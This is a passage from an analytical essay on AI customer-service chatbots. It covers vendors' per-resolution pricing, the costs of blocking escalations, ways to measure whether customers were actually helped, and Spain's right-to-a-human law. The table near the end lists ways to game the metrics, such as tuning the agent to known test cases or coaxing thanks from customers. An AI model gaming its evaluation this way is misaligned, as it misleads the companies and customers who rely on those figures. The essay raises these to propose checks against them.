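| 24 | $1,440,000 | $1,620,000 | −$180,000 |

Every month of blocking, including the first, costs the company a net $30,000. Yet even a finance director who adds the two budgets sees a running gain until month 18, and the head of support, who sees only her own budget, never sees a loss.

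A company would also struggle to notice customers leaving because of its chatbot. If it has a million customers and normally loses 20,000 a month, losing another 300 would raise the monthly rate from 2% to 2.03%. The sales department, whose figures would fall, is more likely to blame the price or a competitor than a button in the chat window.

The threshold is 0.2 points for a customer worth $3,000 and 10 points for one worth $60, so a company with low-value customers can block many escalations before it loses money. Taxpayers can't leave the IRS at all. The threshold is an average over all blocked escalations. If the chatbot goes on to solve most of those problems, few customers will have a reason to leave, and the department's saving is real.

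### What AI vendors charge for

Many companies buy their AI agent from a vendor, and under some contracts the vendor also benefits when more problems are counted as resolved. Business software is usually priced per employee who uses it, but several vendors now charge for each problem their AI agent resolves, so the bill depends on the definition of "resolved". Zendesk, which sells customer service software, complains that this definition "varies wildly" across the market.

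Its competitor Intercom charges $0.99 for each "outcome" its AI agent, Fin, achieves. Most outcomes are resolutions, which are either confirmed, when the customer types something like "that helped", or assumed, when she leaves without asking for more help. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide for buyers, the company charges for an assumed resolution even when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves.

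Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects that a customer is frustrated and hands her to a human, or if she never replies to a clarifying question. If she returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period. But when a customer asks for a person, Fin can first ask her for some details, and if she gives up at that point, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. It also charges for some handoffs to a human, where the buyer has set up a procedure that ends in one.

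Descriptions of this pricing tend to make it sound better than it is. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, published by Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, states that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Intercom's own terms are looser. One buyer wrote on Intercom's user forum that many assumed resolutions were unresolved, usually when the query was complicated or personal, but gave no count (Wright, 2026, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*). An attempt to have Fin pass silent customers to staff failed because Fin then sent everyone to staff, even those with basic questions.

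Salesforce launched its Help Agent in July 2026 and charges $2 for each resolution. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists the same price for 20 standard actions, such as looking up an order, but a resolution also includes data use that Salesforce would otherwise bill separately. At the launch, Salesforce promised not to charge if a customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy".

The rules behind that promise are narrower, as Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explained to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, the customer doesn't escalate and her last feedback isn't explicitly negative. If she gives no feedback, it counts as resolved once it passes two hours for messages or ten minutes for voice. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje replied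 that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Salesforce can therefore charge for a session even if the customer left unhappy, as long as she didn't complain.

Zendesk has moved furthest from charging for conversations just because the customer stopped replying. Under its 2024 rules, it counted some automatic replies as resolutions if nobody answered within 72 hours. Since 18 May 2026, it has waited 72 hours and then used a language model to assess the conversation. If the model classifies the request as satisfactorily resolved, Zendesk calls this a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution" and does not charge.

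This is a better rule than the other two, but the model evaluates only the text. If the chatbot wrongly promises a shopper her refund in ten days and she thanks it, the conversation could easily pass. The model also belongs to Zendesk, even though the company advertises its decisions as independent confirmation. In *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, Díaz (2026) found no outside audit of the model and no documented way to dispute its decisions. Díaz writes for a competitor, so buyers should ask Zendesk about both points before relying on the review.

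The same update changed the headline figure that buyers see, the automated resolution rate. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too. If 400 of a company's 1,000 conversations end in verified resolutions and 200 in contained ones, its rate rises from 40% to 60%. Zendesk warned buyers about this and recalculated up to two years of past data, so the dashboard is consistent. But a manager who compares the dashboard with a slide from last year would see a large improvement even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

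Sierra builds AI customer service agents for other companies and negotiates each contract individually. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists a resolved conversation, an extra sale and a "saved cancellation" among the outcomes it can charge for. Sierra and the buyer agree on the criteria in advance, and Sierra usually doesn't charge for an escalation.

| Vendor | Price | What triggers a charge | How long before silence counts | What a buyer can check or dispute |
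|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 per outcome | The customer asks for no more help after an answer | 24 hours, when Fin runs on another company's software | Each billed conversation; the charge comes off if the customer returns to it |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2 per resolution | Two turns, no escalation, no negative final feedback | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for voice | Transcripts, to check that Salesforce applied its rules |
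| Zendesk | No public rate | No follow-up, and Zendesk's model judges the request resolved | 72 hours, then the model's check | A list of the resolutions it counted |
| Sierra | Negotiated | An outcome the contract defines | Depends on the contract | Criteria agreed in advance |

The 24-hour figure for Fin comes from its terms for companies that use it with other vendors' software. The Zendesk price is missing partly because of how Zendesk bills. It gives each company a monthly allowance of $2 to $10 per seat and by default charges for anything beyond that. IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents* put the starting price at $1.50 per resolution in 2025.

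The stated periods are all too short for the customer with the missing refund. If the AI agent tells her the money will arrive within ten working days, every stated period will have ended more than a week before she can know whether that is true. If she then phones or starts a new chat, Intercom's rule about returning to the same conversation may not apply.

A buyer's right to dispute a charge is also limited by what the rules measure. Salesforce's transcripts can show that a customer asked for a human and that Salesforce billed for the conversation anyway, but not whether a customer who stopped typing was satisfied.

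### Whose interests does the price align?

Vendors that charge for results argue that this pricing gives them a reason to care whether their product works. Sierra points out that a vendor selling per-seat licences for human agents loses revenue when its AI replaces them, so it has a reason to let the AI perform poorly. A vendor that charges per conversation earns as much from a failure as from a success. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) adds that charging for results forces the company's engineers, sales staff and support staff to concentrate on delivering them.

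Much of this is right. At $2 per conversation, a company with 1,000 conversations pays Salesforce $2,000 whether or not its customers' problems are resolved. At $2 per resolution and the 70% rate Salesforce reports for its own help site, the company pays $1,400, and Salesforce bears the cost of the failures that customers make known. Sierra also acknowledges that this kind of pricing is more complex than the alternatives, and warns of "endless debate" where nobody can tell what the software contributed.

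Intercom earns the same for an assumed resolution as for a real one. Suppose Fin answers 1,000 customers. It solves the problems of 500, another 300 give up quietly and are counted as assumed resolutions, and 200 reach a human. Intercom earns $792, of which $297 comes from the customers who gave up. If a software change then leads another 100 people to give up before they reach a human, Intercom earns $99 more. The buyer's support department is $501 better off, because it avoids 100 human contacts at $6 each and pays Intercom $99. The pricing therefore aligns Intercom's interests with those of the support department, but not with those of the 100 customers, who are not party to the contract.

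The vendor, Intercom, also charges a $0.99 fee, which reduces the saving from blocking an escalation to $5.01. The company as a whole therefore loses money once blocking raises the customer's chance of leaving by about 1.7 percentage points, instead of 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers contractors as well as employees. In the model, strong incentives work best when the person who earns them also owns whatever suffers from neglect. A McDonald's franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales but also bears the loss if the restaurant deteriorates. A salaried manager of a company-owned restaurant doesn't bear that loss, and typically receives no bonus on sales or profit. In customer service, the asset at risk is customers' goodwill, which belongs to the company that hires the vendor. A vendor paid per resolution therefore has a strong incentive but doesn't own the goodwill its work can damage,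 much like a salaried restaurant manager on a large commission.

Real vendors have more to lose than the model assumes. A buyer that notices its customers leaving can cancel the contract, and bad reviews reduce sales. By default, Fin hands frustrated customers to a human for free, which is hard to explain if Intercom cared only about earning the next $0.99. But the threat of cancellation works only if the buyer notices the problem, and a buyer that judges the vendor by its resolution rate may not. The model implies that piece rates should be used only with careful quality checks, and Zendesk's verification step is an attempt at such a check.

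### Announcing savings before the results are in

Some companies made it harder for themselves to change their minds. Klarna put a dollar figure on its chatbot's savings after a month and later made lower support costs part of its case to investors. After that, bad news about the chatbot could hurt the company's standing with investors as well as its support budget. Siemiatkowski criticised the focus on cost four months before the listing, so Klarna did not keep quiet about its doubts until it had sold its shares. Investors' expectations may have delayed him, but that is an inference.

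Job cuts make a bad decision slower and more expensive to reverse. Suppose the company in the split-budget example learns in its third month that blocking 10,000 escalations is costing it a net $30,000 a month. If it still has its human agents, it can reopen the escalation route the next day. If it has let 20 of them go, it must first spend $100,000 to recruit and train replacements, at $5,000 each, and the new agents may need three months before they can do the work. The reversal still pays for itself eventually, but a manager who has to meet a quarterly budget has a strong reason to wait.

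Cuts can also remove the people best placed to notice problems. At Commonwealth Bank, staff on the phones warned that calls were rising. The bank announced the 45 job cuts within two months of launching the bot, too early to know what demand would be later in the year. It could reverse the decision quickly because the affected workers could still keep their jobs.

Acting before the results are in doesn't require investors or redundancies, as Alibaba's next-day launch of its AI agent showed.

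### When friction pays

In all of these explanations, the harm to customers is a side effect that the company would rather avoid. In 2019 the marketing scholars Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu published a model in which the harm is useful to the company.

In one model, a company handles complaints in tiers. The first tier, such as a call-centre operator, can offer only a little compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, which takes time and is irritating (the model's "hassle costs"). People with small losses or weak claims tend to stop at the first tier, so the company makes larger payments only to those who persist. It can prefer this arrangement even if giving the first tier full authority would cost nothing to organise.

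A hypothetical example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a company owes 1,000 customers $50 each. The first tier of support can offer only $20, and customers must escalate to get the other $30, which costs the company $6 per escalation. Half of the customers decide the $30 is worth the trouble and escalate, while the other half take the $20. The company pays out $35,000 and spends $3,000 on escalations, which is $12,000 less than paying everyone in full. If each lost customer costs $300, the company loses money on the tiers once they drive away more than 40 people.

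The customers who lose out in this example are those who find it hardest to persist, such as people who work long hours or struggle with the language. Tiers are easier to defend when many claims are false, because without them honest customers pay for the false claims through higher prices. But the hassle deters honest customers who lack patience or free time as well as dishonest ones.

A chatbot suits the first tier of customer service because it can talk to many people at once and the company can decide exactly what it is allowed to give them. An AI agent that can explain the refund policy but can't issue a refund works the way Dukes and Zhu describe, whether or not anyone intended it to. Companies also have innocent reasons to withhold that authority, since an AI agent could issue refunds by mistake or to fraudsters.

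The same problem is more serious with cancellations. If a vendor earns a fee for each "saved cancellation", it earns one when a subscriber accepts a better offer and stays, but it could also earn one when a subscriber gives up trying to cancel. That depends on how the contract defines a save, and Sierra's public descriptions don't include that definition.

### Error or choice?

Internal documents are the best evidence of whether a company acted deliberately or made a mistake, because both can produce identical logs. If the business case for a chatbot lists abandoned refund claims as a saving, the company chose to make refunds harder to claim. The company made an error if it assumed that the chatbot would solve 80% of problems and never checked.

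Without company documents, it helps to compare how easily different customers can get help. If a company has overestimated its chatbot, people who want to buy should be frustrated about as often as people who want refunds. If buyers reach a human in one minute and people who are cancelling wait an hour, overestimating the chatbot is a poor explanation for the difference, though the company may only be putting its staff where they bring in the most money.

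The level of competition is weak evidence of whether a company made its service difficult on purpose or by mistake. Where customers have few alternatives, deliberate friction should be worst and mistakes should last longest, because few customers can leave over either. The company's response once it knows of the harm is better evidence, provided that it can afford a quick repair. A company that takes months to recruit agents may have made an honest mistake, but that is much less likely if it leaves a wrong statement in its chatbot for months after a customer has pointed it out.

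| Case | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Its chief executive said cost had weighed too heavily and the result was lower quality | That the company foresaw the lower quality and accepted it |
| Commonwealth Bank | The bank said its first assessment had missed relevant considerations | That it overlooked rising calls because it wanted the savings |
| HMRC | It ended about a third of calls after recorded messages that sent people online | That it counted on some callers giving up |
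| Social Security Administration | It stopped publishing the longer waits, and its commissioner said he didn't want to discourage callers | That it wanted to look better than it was |
| Air Canada | An employee conceded the chatbot's error, and the airline still refused the refund | That it expected the customer to drop the claim |

Air Canada's conduct fits the hassle-cost model well. It offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, less than a third of the damages the tribunal later awarded, and Moffatt had to bring a legal claim to get more. The airline knew what its chatbot had said by February 2023 at the latest, so it refused the refund deliberately. But if it believed that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, it might have offered the coupon out of politeness. Records of how Air Canada set the value of such coupons, and of how many customers accepted one and dropped their complaints, would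 be better evidence of a policy than anything in the tribunal's decision.

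## Which measurements and rules would show the gap sooner?

A company with enough customers can find out within about two months whether its chatbot leaves more problems unsolved than its human staff did. To do this, it has to keep a few customers on the old service, follow everyone long enough to see what happened to them, and pay people to read some of the conversations. Laws that guarantee access to a human can also help, but they mostly regulate how quickly someone answers.

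Few researchers follow AI agents for long. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias et al., 2025) reviews 84 papers on evaluating these systems and reports that 83% used technical measures such as accuracy, 30% measured how people experienced the system, and 5% tracked results over time. These figures are rough, and they can't all be right, because the review also puts the share measuring people's experience at 34% among academic papers and 57% among industry papers, both above the overall 30%.

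### Keep some customers on the old service

Suppose a company handles 100,000 chats a month and wants to have an AI agent answer customers before its human staff do. It randomly picks 5% of customers as a holdout group, whose chats still go straight to a human. It should randomise by customer rather than by chat, because if a customer gets the AI agent on Monday and a human on Thursday, the company can't tell which conversation made her write again on Friday.

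The company also has to count everyone it assigned to the AI agent, including people who escalated or quit within a minute. Otherwise it would compare the holdout group only with customers who liked the AI agent enough to stay.

Withholding the AI agent from 5% of customers gives up about 5% of the savings, which is cheap for what the company learns. But if the agent takes over simple requests, the queue for human staff gets shorter for everyone, including the holdout group, so the test understates how much waiting the agent saved. A company with several support centres could avoid this by introducing the agent at some of them, chosen at random.

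The holdout should continue for some months after launch. T-Tech no longer had a comparison group when satisfaction came in lower after launch.

### How many chats does the test need?

For a measure like repeat contact, where each chat either leads to another or doesn't, the usual formula for the number of chats in each of two equal groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

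Here p₁ and p₂ are the repeat contact rates under the old and new service. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size (80% power).

Taobao's rate was 43%. To detect a two-point change in either direction, a company needs about 9,600 chats per group. A one-point change takes about four times as many, and a four-point change takes about a quarter as many.

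An uneven split requires more chats in total than an even one, but fewer in the smaller group. With a 5% holdout, the company would need about 5,100 holdout chats and 96,000 others, or roughly one month's traffic.

The formula assumes that chats are independent, but chats handled by the same worker aren't. Some workers are better than others, so 200 chats from one person carry less information than one chat each from 200 people. Statisticians therefore multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of chats per worker and r is how alike one worker's chats are. With 200 chats per worker and an r of only 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, and the company needs nearly 29,000 chats per group. This matters most when a company randomises workers, as Alibaba did. Its test had roughly 20,000 suitable chats per group, and the 2.3-point rise in repeat contact it found was still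 uncertain.

A company also needs to split results by type of request, because an average across all chats hid the AI agent's low ratings at Alibaba. But 20 types would need 20 times the sample, and if nothing had changed, about one of them would still set off a false alarm at 5% significance. The company would do better to choose a handful of types before the test starts, including those where a wrong answer would harm customers most. For rare types, it can pool several months of data or accept that it will notice only large changes.

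### Following customers after the chat

A measure of repeat contact is only useful if it covers every way a customer can come back. If the company counts only repeat chats, it will record a success when she gives up on the chatbot and phones, emails or disputes the charge with her bank. The company can link these contacts through her customer number and the order they concern. The period it tracks should also match what it told her, so seven days is too short for a refund promised within ten working days.

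For refunds, deliveries and replacement cards, the company can often check the outcome in its own records without asking the customer. If the payment system shows no refund after three weeks, the chat did not solve the problem, even if it ended politely.

Other problems need a survey, sent after the promised fix should have happened. Most customers won't answer, but the company can correct for some of the bias because it knows things about the ones who don't. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 customers contacted it again and 6,000 did not:

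| | Customers | Answered the survey | Said the problem was solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came back | 4,000 | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Did not come back | 6,000 | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,100 | 800 (73%) |

The raw figure is 73%. If the company weights each group by its true size, it gets 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 80%, or 64%.

This correction works only if the people who answered resemble the others in their group. Among the 6,000 who never came back, those who gave up in disgust may be the least likely to fill in a form. The company can check this by phoning a few hundred randomly chosen non-responders and offering them a small payment to answer. If only half of them say the problem was solved, even the corrected figure was too high.

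### Why experts should read a sample

Repeat contact and surveys both miss customers who believe a wrong answer, so someone who knows the rules has to read conversations and check them against customers' accounts. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes T-Tech's trials of two candidate AI agents with similar containment rates, 82.2% and 84.4%. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first agent's conversations but only 0.9% of the second's.

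T-Tech's limit for critical errors was 5%, and in the main test the chosen agent made them in 0.7% of 722 reviewed cases. But the limit was loose, since the candidate with more than three times as many critical errors would also have passed. At 100,000 conversations a month, a 5% rate would mean critical errors for 5,000 customers.

A cheaper method is to treat past replies by human staff as the right answers and score the AI agent on how closely it matches them. T-Tech checked 8,680 factual claims in such replies and could fully verify only about three-quarters from the rules and records its AI agent could see. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, so many of them may have been true, but an AI agent trained to copy them would have been making claims without enough evidence.

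A company can afford to have experts review a sample of conversations. Reading 600 conversations at ten minutes each takes 100 hours. If five people read each one, it takes 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people. The records might also help the company if a customer sues over a wrong answer.

### Can a language model find the unhappy customers?

Software can read every conversation, which no team of reviewers could do. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, June 2026) tested this on 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated only 5.55% of them. GPT-5.4 read the text and estimated each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. A separate prompt classified the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative, which is the "sentiment analysis" many companies already use.

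| Compared with 3,911 customer ratings | Satisfaction estimate | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the rating | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Share of low ratings (1 to 3) it found | 31% | 30% |
| Share of its warnings that were right | 51% | 29% |

The satisfaction estimate is a better tool than sentiment, mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. Of the 355 low ratings, the estimate found about 110, and it wrongly flagged about 105 other customers. Sentiment found about as many but wrongly flagged about 260. Both missed more than two-thirds of the unhappy customers. The estimate matched customers' ratings of whether a conversation went well or badly 91% of the time, which is no better than labeling every conversation a success, because 91% of the ratings were good.

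Like Zendesk's model, this model used only the text, and many of the customers it missed were polite. One person whose donation had gone through twice described "a definite run around" and gave the lowest rating, but the model estimated their satisfaction at 4.

Potteiger's company, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis and ran the study on its own platform, so an independent group needs to repeat the comparison. The company does disclose weaknesses in the study, including that people who left ratings were somewhat happier than the rest. The study's largest category, "tolerated friction", deserves more doubt. It covers the 62% of conversations in which the customer seemed satisfied but had reported a problem. Since people usually contact support because they have a problem, many of these may be cases that staff or software solved.

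It is sensible to use such a model to help choose which conversations experts read. Suppose it flags 600 of 10,000 conversations. Experts read 300 of the flagged ones and find that half went wrong, then read 300 of the others at random and find that 6% did. That implies 300 failures among the flagged conversations and 564 among the rest, or 8.6% of all conversations. A company that read only flagged conversations would miss the 564 failures among the rest.

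### How Nubank checks its AI judges

Nubank also uses language models as judges, but on narrower questions and with human judgments as the standard. For its card-delivery agent, the company tested five points, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data properly, with between 90 and 888 examples for each. Three analysts who knew the business labelled each example pass or fail and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority decided the label.

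Gupta and colleagues then used software to rewrite the judge's instructions until its verdicts came closer to the analysts', and tested the result on examples they had set aside. On the delivery-data check, always giving the more common verdict would be right 57% of the time. The judge was right 58% of the time with handwritten instructions and 73% with the rewritten ones, so it was still wrong about a quarter of the time. On another point, its score rose from 69% to 89%, compared with 78% for always giving the more common verdict. That test used only 27 cases, 30% of the 90 examples, so the judge got three more right than it would have by always giving the more common verdict.

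Nubank also measured how often different models agreed as judges, using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each pass 80% of conversations, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. After the rewriting, two of the models reached 0.95 on one point. High agreement means that the instructions are clear, but the verdicts can still be wrong because two models can make the same mistake.

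Nubank first releases new versions that pass these checks to 1% of customers, then watches satisfaction, escalations and errors before expanding the release. Across the 11 versions of the card-delivery agent, those in which the judges found fewer failures also tended to have happier customers. This is encouraging, but later versions could also do more, such as replace a card. The judges may therefore be good at spotting a version that can do more but much worse at choosing between two with the same tools.

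### Simulated complaints before launch

A company can also find some faults before customers encounter them. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 2,500 complaints based on real ones posted on X, covering airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride hailing and delivery. One language model plays a customer who knows the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on how the AI agent responds. Another model scores the finished conversation from 1 to 5 on how the AI agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the remedy was fair.

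The AI agents often offered money before the customer had fully explained the complaint. In one set of tests, Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply 92% of the time, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 31% of the time and made its first offer in its second reply another 48% of the time. Such conversations can be short and pleasant even if no one finds out what went wrong.

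Simulated customers accepted many of these poor resolutions. In the airline tests, 86% of those who dealt with Qwen3-32B agreed to a resolution, but its average score was only 2.9 out of 5. A company that counted agreements would have thought it was doing well.

The tests are useful for comparing instructions. A written procedure raised GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92, but adding examples of past cases to the procedure lowered it to 3.58. A company could discover that in an afternoon, whereas a live test would risk mishandling real complaints.

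However, simulated customers don't lose money or come back the next week, and the AI agents had no access to a real company's systems or full policies. Ng and colleagues also didn't compare the agents with human staff. Some of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more patient. These tests can rule out a bad AI agent, but a live test is needed to show that a good one helps.

### How each measure could be gamed

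Goodhart's law applies to these measures too, once somebody's bonus depends on them.

| Measure | How to game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Understaff the human team, so the old service looks worse | Compare waiting times with those before the test |
| Repeat contact | Log the second contact as a new issue, or make it harder to get in touch | Match by customer and order; include complaints and disputed payments |
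| Delayed survey | Send it only to people whose refund arrived | Let another department draw the sample |
| Expert review | Loosen the definition of an error | Have new reviewers re-score old conversations |
| Results by type | Move failures into "other" | Classify the request from the customer's first message |
| Satisfaction estimate by a model | Teach the chatbot to coax a "thank you" out of customers | Compare with account records |
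| Simulated complaints | Tune the AI agent to the known test cases | Keep some cases secret |

If a company counts customers by the group they started in, it also can't raise its AI agent's ratings by handing difficult customers to humans, because those customers still count in the AI agent's group.

The person who runs the chatbot shouldn't also define its success. Vendors shouldn't define it either, particularly those that charge per resolution. A finance or audit department can control the definitions, and it should recalculate past results whenever a definition changes.

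### Spain's right to a human

A company that doesn't want to know how its customers fared won't set up any of this, so some governments are considering rules instead. Spain has gone furthest. Its customer service law took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026), though the law's preamble mentions six months. The deadline still stood in October, according to *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026), and *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (El Derecho, 2026) still described the adaptation period in late November. As of early December 2026, the law is in force, but its main duties won't apply for about three weeks and there are no results to judge it by.

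The official text, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), covers basic services such as water, electricity, passenger transport and post, whatever the company's size. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. Companies may use AI, but they must provide a trained human to any customer who wants one.

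The law firm Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente en la normativa de protección* (2026) explains that companies must on average connect 95% of callers who ask for a human within three minutes of the request, and that dissatisfied customers can then insist on a supervisor. *Monlex informa sobre Ley 10/2025 de atención al cliente* (2026), a circular from the Balearic business federation CAEB, says that the option of a human must be available from the main menu at any point and that companies can't cut people off because the wait is long. HMRC's practice of ending calls after a recorded message would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

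### Does a three-minute limit measure help?

The Spanish law's rule on answering calls measures how long customers wait, so a company could comply by connecting every caller in two minutes to someone who can't issue a refund. Faster answers also don't fix a problem described in the law's preamble, that customers call repeatedly and get conflicting information from untrained staff. The IRS met its target for answered calls while letters piled up, and a Spanish company could do the same.

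A company can also meet the three-minute limit while up to 5% of callers wait much longer. If it can average over a whole year, it could miss the limit every Monday and make up for it on quiet days. It might also delay the start of the clock by having its chatbot gather a few details before logging the request for a human.

Spain's law also requires companies to resolve complaints within 15 working days, or five for wrongful charges, and to have accredited outside auditors check them every year, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. Kiwa is a certification company that sells services to companies that have to comply. The deadline for complaints is closer to what customers care about than the law's deadline for answering, although a company can meet it by sending a refusal on day 14. The audits check whether a company's published measurements are reliable,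 but an accurate figure can still leave out most of what matters, as with the Social Security Administration's seven-minute wait. Banks and other financial companies are exempt from the law's articles on evaluation and audits because they have their own supervisors.

The best argument for a right to a human is that it could expose a bad chatbot sooner, even though it doesn't measure whether customers were helped. Containment is a better guide to resolution when customers can easily leave the chatbot. The company also learns which requests make people ask for a human.

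### What would fast answers cost?

Companies can fairly object that a strict limit means paying staff to wait for calls. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives an idea of how many. It assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up. With calls of six minutes each, it gives:

| | 100 calls an hour | 1,000 calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed to answer about 85% within three minutes | 12 | 103 |
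| Staff needed to answer at least 95% | 14 | 105 |
| Increase | 17% | 2% |

The objection is therefore strong for a small water company and weak for a large retailer. A large company can lose some of the advantage of its size by splitting staff into small specialist teams, each with its own queue. Sudden peaks in calls are harder for companies of any size. An airline that cancels 50 flights in a storm can't hire extra staff for that afternoon, and keeping enough staff all year would raise fares. The money might also do more good elsewhere. If most callers want late refunds, paying refunds on time would help them more than answering their calls faster.

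The Spanish legislature replies in the preamble that these duties are the minimum customers need to exercise their rights. That may be true of access to a human, but the preamble includes no calculation showing why the limit should be three minutes and 95% rather than, say, five minutes and 90%.

### Weaker rules in the United States

The Keep Call Centers in America Act is a bill that has made little progress. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it on 29 July 2025, and it went to the Senate commerce committee the same day, according to GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). As of June 2026, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* page on the tracker wtfvote.us showed no further action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

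A bill from Senators Gallego and Justice would require call-centre workers to disclose where they are or whether the company is using AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Access*). Industry lawyers interpret the bill to mean that one button press or spoken command must be enough to get a transfer (TCPAWorld, *Who wants to talk to AI?*, 2025). Neither account mentions a maximum wait, so a company might comply by transferring customers into an hour-long queue.

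The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) is mainly about jobs. It penalises employers that move call-centre work abroad, for example by barring them from federal grants for five years. Its definitions cover transfers to another country, so a company that replaced an Ohio call centre with software running in Ohio would apparently escape the penalties. Keeping the work in the country would also raise labour costs for many companies, and an American agent might have no more power to fix a problem than a foreign one.

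The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, took a softer approach in its 2023 report on banks' chatbots. According to Meimandi and colleagues, the report found that poor chatbot design led to widespread harm, including fees and lost trust, but they don't say how many customers it affected. A report can warn banks and guide investigators, but it can't by itself give customers a right to speak to a human or set a time limit.

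None of these measures requires a company to find out whether customers' problems were solved. Spain could add that requirement fairly cheaply because it already requires yearly audits. An auditor could randomly select 400 customers who never reached a human, wait a month, then phone them to ask whether their problem had been solved. If all of them answered, the estimated share of customers whose problem was solved would be accurate to within about five percentage points.
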